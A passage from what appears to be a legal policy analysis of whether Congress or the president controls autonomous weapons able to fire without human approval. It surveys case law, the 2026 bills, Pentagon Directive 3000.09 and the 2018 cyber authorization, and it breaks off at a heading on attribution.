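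The court has been even more lenient about delegation in foreign affairs. In 1935 it struck down broad delegations in domestic laws, but the next year, in the Curtiss-Wright case, it upheld a law that let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to two countries at war in South America. It reasoned that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs. *Delegating War Powers* notes that scholars have sharply criticised the court's account of history, and that the law was narrow and did not let the president start a war.

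Early practice gives little support to broad delegation. Before the Civil War, Congress rarely delegated the power to start a war, and did so only on narrow terms. Broad permissions became common only in the Cold War, as Congress and presidents dealt with nuclear deterrence and the defence of allies. Even then, opponents kept raising constitutional objections. One account of this history concludes that it does not show war powers to be either uniquely delegable or uniquely impossible to delegate. Beach is more critical, arguing in *Authorization and Delegation* that modern authorizations conflict with the Constitution as its framers understood it, and that Congress had to approve hostilities against another state before they began.

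Several justices have wanted to revive the nondelegation doctrine. In Gundy v. United States (2019), Justice Gorsuch, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent for a stricter test but suggested that it might not apply to foreign affairs. *Delegating National Security* (Knowles, 2021) objects that an exception for national security would defeat the doctrine's purpose of protecting individual liberty and the separation of powers. In June 2025 the court kept the old test when it upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme by six votes to three.

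Judges have practical reasons to stay out of war cases. The president has some military power of his own, so it is hard to tell how much a statute adds to it, and Congress cannot foresee every crisis. Courts also dislike ruling on a war before it starts. In early 2003 soldiers, their parents and members of Congress sued to stop the invasion of Iraq, arguing partly that Congress had unlawfully handed its power to the president. A federal appeals court dismissed the case a week before the invasion, ruling that it was too early to decide.

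A challenge to software-initiated force might do better if it relied on the wording of the authorizing statute. The Iraq law let the president use force "as he determines", and a court could ask whether he had determined anything if a model chose the moment and the target. The government would reply that section 302 lets a president delegate unless a law forbids it, and that he had chosen to deploy the system. But the general delegation statute covers delegation to officials, so the government would still have to show that a responsible official had made the determination before the weapon fired.

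## Can Congress limit force that software initiates?

If Congress passed a law against letting weapons open fire by themselves, a president might argue that it does not bind him because he commands the armed forces. The Constitution offers some support to both sides. It lets Congress declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy, and make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of the forces. Congress also controls the money, though it cannot fund the army for more than two years at a time. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Hardly anyone disputes that Congress decides how many ships the navy has, or that the president decides which admiral leads them into battle. A rule about when a ship's software may fire falls between those two kinds of decision.

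### Youngstown and the "lowest ebb"

The leading case is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. Congress had not given him that power, and five years earlier it had rejected a proposal to do so. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

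Justice Robert Jackson voted with the majority, and lawyers now rely on his separate opinion more than on the court's. He divided presidential actions into three categories by what Congress has done about them. If Congress has authorized an action, the president has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a court will rarely stop him. If Congress has neither allowed nor forbidden it, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where both branches may have authority and the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. If Congress has forbidden it, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject, so he can win in court only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

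Suppose a president sends armed uncrewed vessels to a disputed reef and lets them fire without human approval. He is in a strong position if Congress has authorized force there, but his authority is uncertain if no law deals with the question. If a law requires a person to approve each shot, he must show that the Constitution leaves the choice of firing mode to him alone. Presidents occasionally win such arguments. In 2015 the Supreme Court let the State Department disregard a law about how passports describe Jerusalem, holding that only the president recognises foreign governments, but that case did not involve the use of force.

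In 2008 the law professors David Barron and Martin Lederman published a two-part history of the president's war powers when he acts against the will of Congress. They found that Congress had regulated the conduct of wars since the founding, and that early presidents seldom claimed a right to ignore such laws. Presidents began to claim exclusive control over tactics under Truman, during the Korean War, and every later administration up to the time of the study except Jimmy Carter's did so in some form. Barron and Lederman accept that the president has a narrow core of exclusive power, so Congress cannot put the armed forces under a commander who does not answer to the president. Their history weakens the claim that exclusive control goes back to the founding, but it doesn't settle whether presidents have such control today, because courts also give weight to long practice and presidents have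 now been making the claim for some 75 years.

### The nuclear bills

Proposals to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons are the clearest test, because few people defend the practice and the argument is almost entirely about who may forbid it. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the U.S. Senate. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, with an autonomous weapon system that was not under "meaningful human control." The bill's definition required people to control both the selection and engagement of targets and the time, place and manner of use. Deeks and Waxman point out that the ban would have applied even after an enemy had struck the United States first. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial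 Intelligence Act* lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors for the House version and no action on it after its introduction.

Congress settled for a statement of policy in the annual defence act it passed in December 2024. Under the provision, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The provision bans nothing and withholds no money. Its wording also refers to carrying out decisions the president has already made, so it applies more clearly to a machine that follows his order than to one that acts without an order.

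In 2026 senators returned to an outright ban, with different wording. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", and the defence secretary could not waive the ban. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would prohibit AI for targeting as well as launch, according to her office's press release, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The bill's text also puts both uses on a list of "high-consequence" applications that need a senior official's written approval and notice to Congress. Those requirements would matter if Congress dropped the ban and kept the list. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put a narrower ban into its draft of the next defence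 act. The draft would keep AI and autonomy out of the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" but does not mention targeting.

These differences could matter in a crisis. A ban on using AI in the "execution" of a launch might cover software that only carries out a president's order, while a ban on using it for the "decision" would not. Without a rule on targeting, software could plan the whole attack and leave the president to approve or reject it. A ban on "artificial intelligence" might not cover a launch system that follows fixed rules, as the Soviet Perimeter system did by some accounts. Markey's bill would have covered such a system because it applied to autonomous weapons whatever software they used.

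### Developing a weapon and using it

Opponents of a nuclear ban can argue that it interferes with tactics. In Fleming v. Page (1850), the Supreme Court described the president as free to employ the forces "in the manner he may deem most effectual". Supporters can reply that Congress would be making policy about a type of weapon, not directing a battle. They can also argue that if Congress may refuse to build a weapon, it may build one and restrict its use. This second argument is too broad. Congress's power to refuse to fund an army does not let it fund one on condition that the Speaker of the House command it.

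There is little precedent either way. Deeks and Waxman found only one law that restricted a president's use of a weapon he already had. It concerned anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed it before it changed what the armed forces did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a partial parallel, put nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian commission, which handed them to the military on the president's orders. Congress regulated who kept the weapons in peacetime but not how the president could fire them.

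Another objection is that the president alone chooses who performs command functions. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued this in 1996, when it opposed a bill that would have stopped presidents from placing American troops under United Nations control. Deeks and Waxman observe that, by that logic, the president might choose a machine. Supporters of a ban reply that it protects the president's command from being taken over by a machine. Senator Slotkin's office (2026), for example, says her bill leaves the launch decision "solely with the Commander-in-Chief". The supporters seem to have the better argument while the president is alive and in contact with his forces. Their argument is less convincing if an attack has killed him, which is the situation an automatic system would be built for, although human successors and commanders could also act then.

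Congress's power to limit such force also depends on the source of the president's authority. In a 1981 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel conceded that Congress can stop a president from delegating a duty that a statute gave him. Congress could therefore authorize him to fight but forbid him to delegate the decision to software. If he relied instead on his own constitutional power to repel an attack, he would have a stronger claim to choose the means. The Office also said he may make arrangements with subordinates so that the chain of command works "swiftly and effectively in time of crisis", which his lawyers could quote in favour of automation.

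Deeks and Waxman suggest that Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by banning spending on the development of an autonomous launch system instead of its use. The president directs the forces he has, but the Constitution gives him no right to a weapon that Congress has declined to fund. A ban on development also deals with emergencies better, because a president cannot switch on a function that nobody has built. If the function existed, he might claim a right to override the law when the nation's survival was at stake. Even if that exception were narrow, engineers would find it hard to build a system that worked only in the cases it covered.

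For conventional weapons, development and use are harder to separate. Patriot and Phalanx crews switch to automatic fire by changing a setting, and a navy could enable a patrol boat to fire by itself with a software update. A development ban would have to cover writing, buying and installing that software. Once the software is installed, a law forbidding officers to turn on automatic fire would be a limit on use and face the same objections as other such limits.

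### Could Congress write the rules of engagement?

The standing rules of engagement tell commanders when they may fire, but no statute or executive order provides for them. Lulu Mansour, a lawyer and US Marine, argues in a 2026 law review note, *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations*, that Congress could enact such rules itself under its power to govern and regulate the forces. The rules could work like the code of military justice, in which Congress sets a baseline and presidents add detail by executive order. The statutory rules could be secret, and commanders would still adapt them to each mission and choose their own tactics. If Congress listed the munitions that troops could use in a certain kind of operation, for example, commanders would decide which of them to use and how.

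Mansour's evidence begins before the Constitution. In 1775 the Continental Congress directed George Washington to send a force, if he thought it practicable, to seize enemy cannon and destroy docks. In 1779 it adopted Baron von Steuben's manual for the army, which included instructions on marching, volley fire and sentry duty. The first Congress under the Constitution kept the existing military rules in force. But the Continental Congress had no separate president to share power with, as Mansour acknowledges, and much of Steuben's manual is about drill.

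The laws of the 1790s are better evidence. During an undeclared naval war with France from 1798 to 1800, Congress specified which ships the navy could capture, and in which circumstances. President Adams's administration gave broader orders, and Captain George Little followed them and seized a ship that the law did not let him take. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little liable for damages despite those orders. The capture laws drew partly on Congress's separate power to make rules about captures, so they do not prove that Congress may regulate everything a navy does. A 1799 law is closer to Mansour's proposal. It set rules for the navy and required commanders' own regulations to be "strictly conformable" to them.

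Members of Congress disagreed even then about how detailed such rules could be. In 1797 Albert Gallatin proposed an amendment to confine new naval vessels to American waters to keep them out of fights elsewhere. Harrison Gray Otis replied that Congress could decide whether ships were for offence or defence, but that telling them exactly where to go interfered with the commander in chief. The amendment failed. But Otis conceded in the same debate that Congress had "the right to direct the public force" and asked only that it use the right sparingly.

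Executive branch lawyers often cite Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". In a 2002 memorandum on interrogation, the Justice Department went much further and argued that Congress could not set the terms on which a president controls wartime operations. The department later withdrew the memorandum, but according to Mansour, its reasoning still influences the executive branch. Mansour thinks future presidents may be tempted to argue that AI requires more freedom from Congress, and that in a war with a rival such as China, one of them could reuse the arguments President George W. Bush's lawyers made about terrorism. Mansour also accepts that presidents' view of their powers has mostly prevailed in practice, partly because Congress let it.

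Mansour writes about wars already under way, not about who may start one. Congress should have an even stronger claim to limit a patrol vessel in peacetime, because a vessel that fires on a foreign ship may start a war, and only Congress can declare war. The president's best counterargument is his power to repel attacks. A law would therefore be easier to defend if it let ships keep stopping missiles already in the air.

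### Four limits on conventional weapons

The table ranks four possible limits from least to most constitutional risk. No court has ruled on any of them as applied to autonomous weapons, so the order is a judgement about which arguments are stronger.

| Limit | Invented example | Congress's best argument | President's best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban on funds | No money to develop, buy or install software that fires at crewed ships by itself | Congress equips the forces | Weak, unless the ban also covers use |
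| 2. Ceiling on effects | Software may fire by itself only at missiles and uncrewed craft | It is a general rule that designers can build in | The permitted response may be too weak to stop an attack |
| 3. No deployment in a named area | No armed uncrewed vessels within 20 miles of the reef | Past laws kept troops out of named countries | The president directs the movement of forces |
| 4. Human approval of the first shot | An officer must approve before a vessel opens fire | People should decide whether hostilities begin | An attack may be over before anyone can approve a reply |

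A funding ban is least open to constitutional challenge when it stops the armed forces from acquiring something. Congress cannot attach a condition to funding that the Constitution forbids, so a ban on spending money to fire without approval is as open to challenge as a direct order not to fire without approval. President Bush made this kind of objection in 2007, when he vetoed a spending bill partly because he thought it directed operations in Iraq.

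A ceiling on effects resembles the munitions list in Mansour's example. The president could still decide where to send the vessels and when to activate them. If engineers built the ceiling into the design, imposing it would be partly a decision about what to buy. The ceiling would also have prevented the deaths at the reef. The risk rises if the ceiling applies in wartime, or if it stops a vessel from protecting a crewed ship against a boat packed with explosives.

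Congress has limited the use of force in named areas in modern times. In 1969 it barred the use of defence funds to send American ground combat troops into Laos or Thailand, and in 1971 it did the same for Cambodia. President Nixon signed both laws. Otis's objection still partly holds, because a ban on one stretch of water comes close to telling an admiral where to sail. The objection would be weaker against a law that kept out only autonomous weapons, since the president could send a crewed ship instead. Congress would also be safer passing such a law before the vessels sailed than ordering them home during a fight.

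A rule on the first shot carries the most risk because it applies at the moment of an attack, when the president's own powers are strongest, and affects who in the chain of command may act. Congress could reduce the risk with exceptions. Slotkin's bill would require appropriate human judgement in the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons, but the defence secretary could waive this for up to a year at a time by certifying that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the system was no more likely than trained people to do something its commander did not intend. The waiver would make the law easier to defend in court, but a determined administration might renew it every year. Congress could instead require approval only before a vessel fired at people outside a war that Congress had authorized. That would carry little more risk than a ceiling on effects.

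The order of the last two limits is debatable, because on Otis's view a general rule about first shots might be more acceptable than a ban on one location. Refusing to buy a weapon is the safest limit, but it would also leave the armed forces without that weapon in a war that Congress supports. Congress could suspend a limit on use in a day.

### Who would enforce a limit?

If a president ignored one of these laws and a vessel killed four foreign coastguards, members of Congress who sued him would probably lose. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that individual members usually cannot sue over a loss of legislative power, and in 2000 a federal appeals court dismissed members' suit over the bombing of Yugoslavia. Suits by service members have also failed. In 2016 a judge dismissed an army captain's claim that Congress had never authorized the war against the Islamic State.

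The coastguards' families would have suffered a real injury, but the law gives them little help. Relatives of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, mainly because the government has not agreed to be sued over wartime combat and the court treated the undeclared fighting in the Gulf as war. The coastguards' families could argue that there was no war until the vessel fired, but they would still face other obstacles, including military secrecy and judges' reluctance to second-guess commanders. The shipowner could sue Captain Little in 1804, but federal law now generally protects officers from personal liability for what they do on duty.

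Congress could make lawsuits easier by giving people harmed by an unlawful engagement a right to sue. The Supreme Court has said that judges traditionally stay out of military affairs unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Such a statute could meet that condition, and it would give courts a specific rule to apply. But a court would still rule months or years after the shots, and it might agree with the president that the limit on force was unconstitutional.

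In theory, officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can also face criminal charges. In 2014 the Obama administration moved five Taliban prisoners out of Guantanamo without the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. Congress's auditors concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but prosecutors work for the president, and nobody was prosecuted.

Presidents can also sign a bill and announce that they will apply it only as far as they think the Constitution allows. Deeks and Waxman predicted that a president might respond this way to a ban on automating nuclear launches, and add that he had no plans to automate them anyway. The legal dispute would then remain unresolved until someone wanted to use such a system. The second Trump administration has been more confrontational. According to an autumn 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, it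 responded to requirements arising from the 2026 defence act either by denying that Congress could limit its power or by refusing outright to comply. The article is critical of the administration and describes its position only in general terms. It concludes that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient president to follow its laws, and has to rely on its control of funding, oversight and, in extreme cases, impeachment.

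A majority in either house can hold hearings and refuse to pass a budget that pays for a particular weapon, but enacting a new limit over a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A ban on development depends less on the president's cooperation than the other limits do, because companies are unlikely to build a weapon if they doubt the government can pay them for it.

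## What limits has Congress written or proposed so far?

Congress has mostly left the rules on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon. The main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department last reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. An officer who sets limits before switching the weapon on may be exercising enough judgment to satisfy it.

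### The Pentagon's own rule

A military service normally needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before it develops a new autonomous weapon, and again before it fields the weapon. Among other things, these officials check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for further input.

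A supervised weapon that its operator can override is exempt from this senior review if it defends a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack and targets equipment, not people. This covers guns such as Phalanx. The 2023 edition added an exemption for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The vessel at the reef might have qualified while its radio link worked, though it is debatable whether a cutter with a crew counts as equipment. If its designers meant the vessel to keep firing without a link, it would need the senior review, because nobody would then be supervising it.

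The three officials could still approve it. The directive is meant to prevent engagements that commanders did not intend, and the navy intended this vessel to return fire. The listed criteria do not include whether an intended engagement might start a war.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. A defense secretary can also rewrite or cancel the directive without asking Congress, because it is an internal order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, orders an update to the directive and requires a review every year. The update is supposed to ensure that new AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It was due by 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public.

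### What Congress has enacted

Congress's laws on autonomous weapons require the Pentagon to report what it does with them. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act deals with notice of waivers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 act also set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses.

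From these reports, members of Congress could learn that the navy had permission to deploy a vessel that fires without a radio link. They could then hold a hearing or try to cut the vessel's funding. But the Pentagon does not need their consent, and it can notify them of a change to a directive after the change takes effect.

### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of the directive into law. The proposal is in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Liang reports that most of the proposal's text follows a bill by senior Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that substantial parts come from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the proposal.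 The same draft would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and create a command for them.

The proposal would mainly require the department to ensure that its personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes this as essentially a ban on lethal force without such judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's part of the text would write the 2023 directive into law. They report that it would also effectively override Trump's memorandum, because the Pentagon could not remove people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

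That is probably an overstatement. A statute would stop a defense secretary from deleting the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the secretary would still decide which level was appropriate. The directive that Kelly wants to codify already allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Some duties in Kelly's stand-alone bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, also apply only as far as practicable or where a system's design makes them appropriate.

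The committee's draft is more specific about equipment. According to Liang, it would require an autonomous weapon to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control. The weapon would also have to send its controllers adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets.

The supervision clause might have saved the four coastguards. If it means that a person must be able to watch and stop the weapon whenever it may fire, the vessel would have had to hold fire once its radio link failed, despite the lieutenant's order on Monday. If it means only that the navy must build a control station and a stop button, the vessel could have complied and still killed them. Congress could settle this by specifying what a weapon must do when it loses contact.

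The draft also requires weapons to comply with international law and the rules of engagement. But the standing rules already let American forces respond to a hostile act without new permission, so a vessel that did this might meet the requirement. International law includes the UN Charter's limits on force, but these are a less useful restraint because governments disagree about what counts as an armed attack.

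The Coons–Reed bill would make the Pentagon sort weapons by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to its personnel and to civilians. It would also require a means to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". These concerns are sensible in a war, but in peacetime a weapon that fires only at warships could pose little danger to civilians and still be very likely to start a conflict.

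The committee's draft would require the Pentagon's independent test office to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The president's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Even at its present size, the office would struggle to run the millions of faultless encounters required in the earlier patrol fleet example. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give Congress real error rates to replace invented ones.

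### Other Senate bills

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would impose design standards to keep both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026). If "control" means control at the moment of firing, the bill would stop a vessel from opening fire alone. But setting limits on a weapon beforehand is also a form of control, so the bill might allow a vessel to fire alone within those limits.

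Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill addresses this timing problem by defining an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In a battle, stopping a gun after its first burst could be soon enough. In a peacetime encounter with a foreign coastguard, even one burst may do unacceptable damage, so an operator would have to intervene before the weapon fired.

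### Two proposals in the House

Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, drafted an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) for the House version of the defence act. It would bar autonomous weapons from using AI for "offensive lethal force" without appropriate levels of human judgement. The secretary could waive the ban because of an imminent threat to national security, but would have to notify Congress within five days and explain the reasons, duration, safeguards and intended mission.

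The word "offensive" makes the ban a poor safeguard against accidental war. A government would call almost any shot by a patrol vessel defensive, and the vessel at the reef was returning fire. The ban also applies only to artificial intelligence, so it might not cover a vessel that follows a one-line rule. The waiver notice is better designed, because Congress would learn within days which weapon was allowed to operate with less human judgement, and for how long.

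In July Barrett joined the Democrats Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee in introducing H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), a sponsor opposes ever letting a machine decide by itself to kill someone, but the bill's text is less strict.

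Its first requirement is that any use of force involving an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon be "subject to human command responsibility". The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending that use of force. This would help investigators at the reef, who could otherwise spend months deciding whether to question the lieutenant, the fleet commander or the ministry. But it would not stop the vessel from firing, because the navy could name the responsible people in advance.

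The second requirement applies when someone decides to use one of these weapons "for an intentionally lethal purpose". The Pentagon would then have to provide "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone is enough, and the bill does not define that term. A navy could also argue that the requirement did not apply because its purpose was to protect the vessel, and the deaths on the cutter were only a consequence.

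The third is the strictest. For five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" with a second source, or with data not generated solely by AI. Read literally, this rule would bar a vessel from firing on the cutter until a person had checked that particular cutter, which would require a radio link. But the Pentagon might read "target" as a type of target, such as any ship that shoots, and verify that type before the patrol. It might also let an operator check a learned model's conclusion against the raw radar readings the model had used, because AI did not generate those readings.

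None of this applies to missile defence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) mentions the exemption in one line, but the exemption is broad. It covers every American missile defence system without conditions, so it would cover Golden Dome's planned interceptors in orbit, even in peacetime. It also covers any other system designed to engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles clearly qualifies. The Pentagon might argue that a gun for stopping armed speedboats also qualifies, and if an armed boat counts as a "weapon", the bill would lose much of its protection against a clash at sea.

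A narrower exemption could cover only incoming objects with nobody aboard. Ships could then defend themselves against missiles and drones without waiting for a human decision, but a person would decide whether to fire on a vessel or aircraft with a crew.

### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July. Liang says it contains less on these subjects than the Senate's version. It would require updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. It would also set up a programme to track AI failures, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

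The Senate has not debated its own version. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk reports that Democrats blocked it, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the size of the budget, not autonomous weapons.

In mid-November the staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected the defence act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). Congress appears not to have agreed on a final text by early December. If it does not enact one before 3 January 2027, the defence bills and H.R. 9729 will expire.

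The Senate's provisions would probably come back. Reed, who co-wrote the bill they are based on, is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take over. To become law, the provisions would still need a majority in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### A limit set by contract

For a time, the most direct American restriction on fully autonomous weapons came from a supplier, Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 it declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Under Trump's June memorandum, no company may be able to block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against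 this or the memorandum's other policies. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people consider this a response to the dispute. A contract can explicitly forbid what Congress has only asked the Pentagon to report on, but it binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon can buy from another. The Pentagon also reasonably argues that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, though that is an argument for Congress to write the limit itself.

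### Starting a fight or choosing targets?

Most of these measures apply in peace as well as in war, but their drafters were thinking mainly about the choice of targets. Outside critics have also concentrated on targeting. Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find important gaps in what Congress is doing to protect civilians. The table instead considers how each measure bears on whether a weapon could put the country into a war.

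| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it stop a system from starting hostilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, under revision | No. Senior officials may refuse a weapon, but they may also approve it |
| Reporting duties | Law | No. Congress learns about weapons, changes and waivers |
| Senate committee's provisions | Draft | Only if "supervision" means a working link whenever the weapon may fire |
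| Slotkin's bill | Introduced | Not reliably. It requires "appropriate" judgement, and the secretary can waive it |
| Schiff's bill | Introduced | Possibly, if control must exist at the moment of firing |
| Barrett's amendment | Proposed | No. It covers only "offensive" force |
| H.R. 9729 | Introduced | Possibly, for five years, if a person must verify each target. Missile defence is exempt |
| Anthropic's terms | In dispute | Only for weapons that use its models |

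The better answers in the table depend on how the Pentagon would interpret an undefined word. Neither House text mentions the War Powers Resolution or distinguishes a shot fired in an authorized war from one fired at a country the United States is at peace with. A clause making that distinction would do more to prevent an accidental war than another reference to human judgement.

### Speed and empty approval

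The executive branch mainly objects that such limits would slow its forces down. In his memorandum, Trump accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" and claims that rivals use autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon reportedly expects, in its unpublished targeting doctrine, that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. Commanders can also point to the Patriot batteries in 2003, which were of little use against missiles once controllers elsewhere had to approve each shot. And if the law makes a weapon wait for a person's approval, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming its communications link.

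H.R. 9729 addresses this objection by requiring a report, within a year, on how far its rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. The objection is strong for missile defence and for an invasion in progress, but much weaker for an uncrewed vessel on a peacetime patrol, where the navy may lose a boat because of a delay but no lives.

Critics on the other side doubt that human approval achieves much. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that H.R. 9729 addresses the right question but that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". If one officer ashore supervises 50 boats and all of them raise an alarm within ten minutes, the officer has 12 seconds for each. At the earlier example's rate of about one real alarm in 50, an officer who approved them all would fire on about 49 harmless crews, and the records would show human approval for every shot.

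A person approving a strike needs good information as much as time. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar cited by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, believes the targeting system relied on old records from when the school was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. "People failed to update a database", he wrote, and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If Baker is right, a person who checked the same database before approving the strike would have made the same mistake.

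The requirement in H.R. 9729 for a second source would partly address the problem, provided the source is independent. It would have been useful to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, but the bill would exempt Patriot because it is a missile defence system.

An officer's approval can be a more effective check at sea in peacetime, because an officer supervising one uncrewed vessel can usually let it retreat while he finds out what has happened. A law could require the vessel to retreat and hold fire whenever the officer has not answered or the link is broken, whereas Patriot in automatic mode fires unless its operator intervenes.

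## How could a legislature authorize such force in advance?

None of the measures before Congress in 2026 specifies where or against whom software may open fire. A legislature could settle this before a system is deployed by authorizing force only under listed conditions. Deeks considers approval beforehand much more powerful than approval afterward, because legislators who vote to bring troops home once fighting has begun risk looking unpatriotic or weak. Autonomy adds to the case for acting early because, she writes, once a state has deployed an autonomous cyber tool that can do serious damage outside its own network, there will be no opportunity to consult Congress about a particular operation.

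### The cyber authorization of 2018

Congress has passed one law of roughly this kind. Section 1642 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 applies to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The "National Command Authority" must first determine that one of these countries is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people, which can include attempts to influence elections. It may then let the secretary of defense, acting through US Cyber Command, take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. The section does not define the National Command Authority, but the law professor Chesney (2018), in *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA*, takes it to mean the president together with the secretary of defense.

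Congress wanted to push the president into acting. The Senate's draft covered only Russia, and the House bill had no such provision. The negotiators added the other three countries, according to their report in the U.S. Congress's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018). They complained of the administration's "passivity" towards Russian operations and said this passivity would encourage more aggression.

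This purpose helps explain why the section is a weak restraint. By its own terms, it does not limit the defense secretary's existing authority over cyber operations, so a president who cannot make the finding may still act on another legal basis. Chesney calls it an AUMF "of a very narrow and specific variety", since it permits nothing outside cyberspace, but adds that it is arguably superfluous because presidents already claim the power to do much more without Congress. A legislature that wanted to restrain software would have to write that the software may act *only* under the listed conditions.

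It is also unclear whether section 1642 covers hostilities. The section provides that it does not "affect" the War Powers Resolution. According to Chesney, the permission may stop short of hostilities, or it may itself be the authorization that the resolution requires. If software could turn a minor exchange into hostilities within minutes, legislators should state in the law whether the permission covers them.

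Section 1642 has no expiry date, and the notes to the US Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, which cite laws up to December 2024, show no amendment to it. But in December 2022 Congress added a similar power that covers any foreign power conducting such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure. Under the later law, the president alone makes the finding.

### Attribution and false flags

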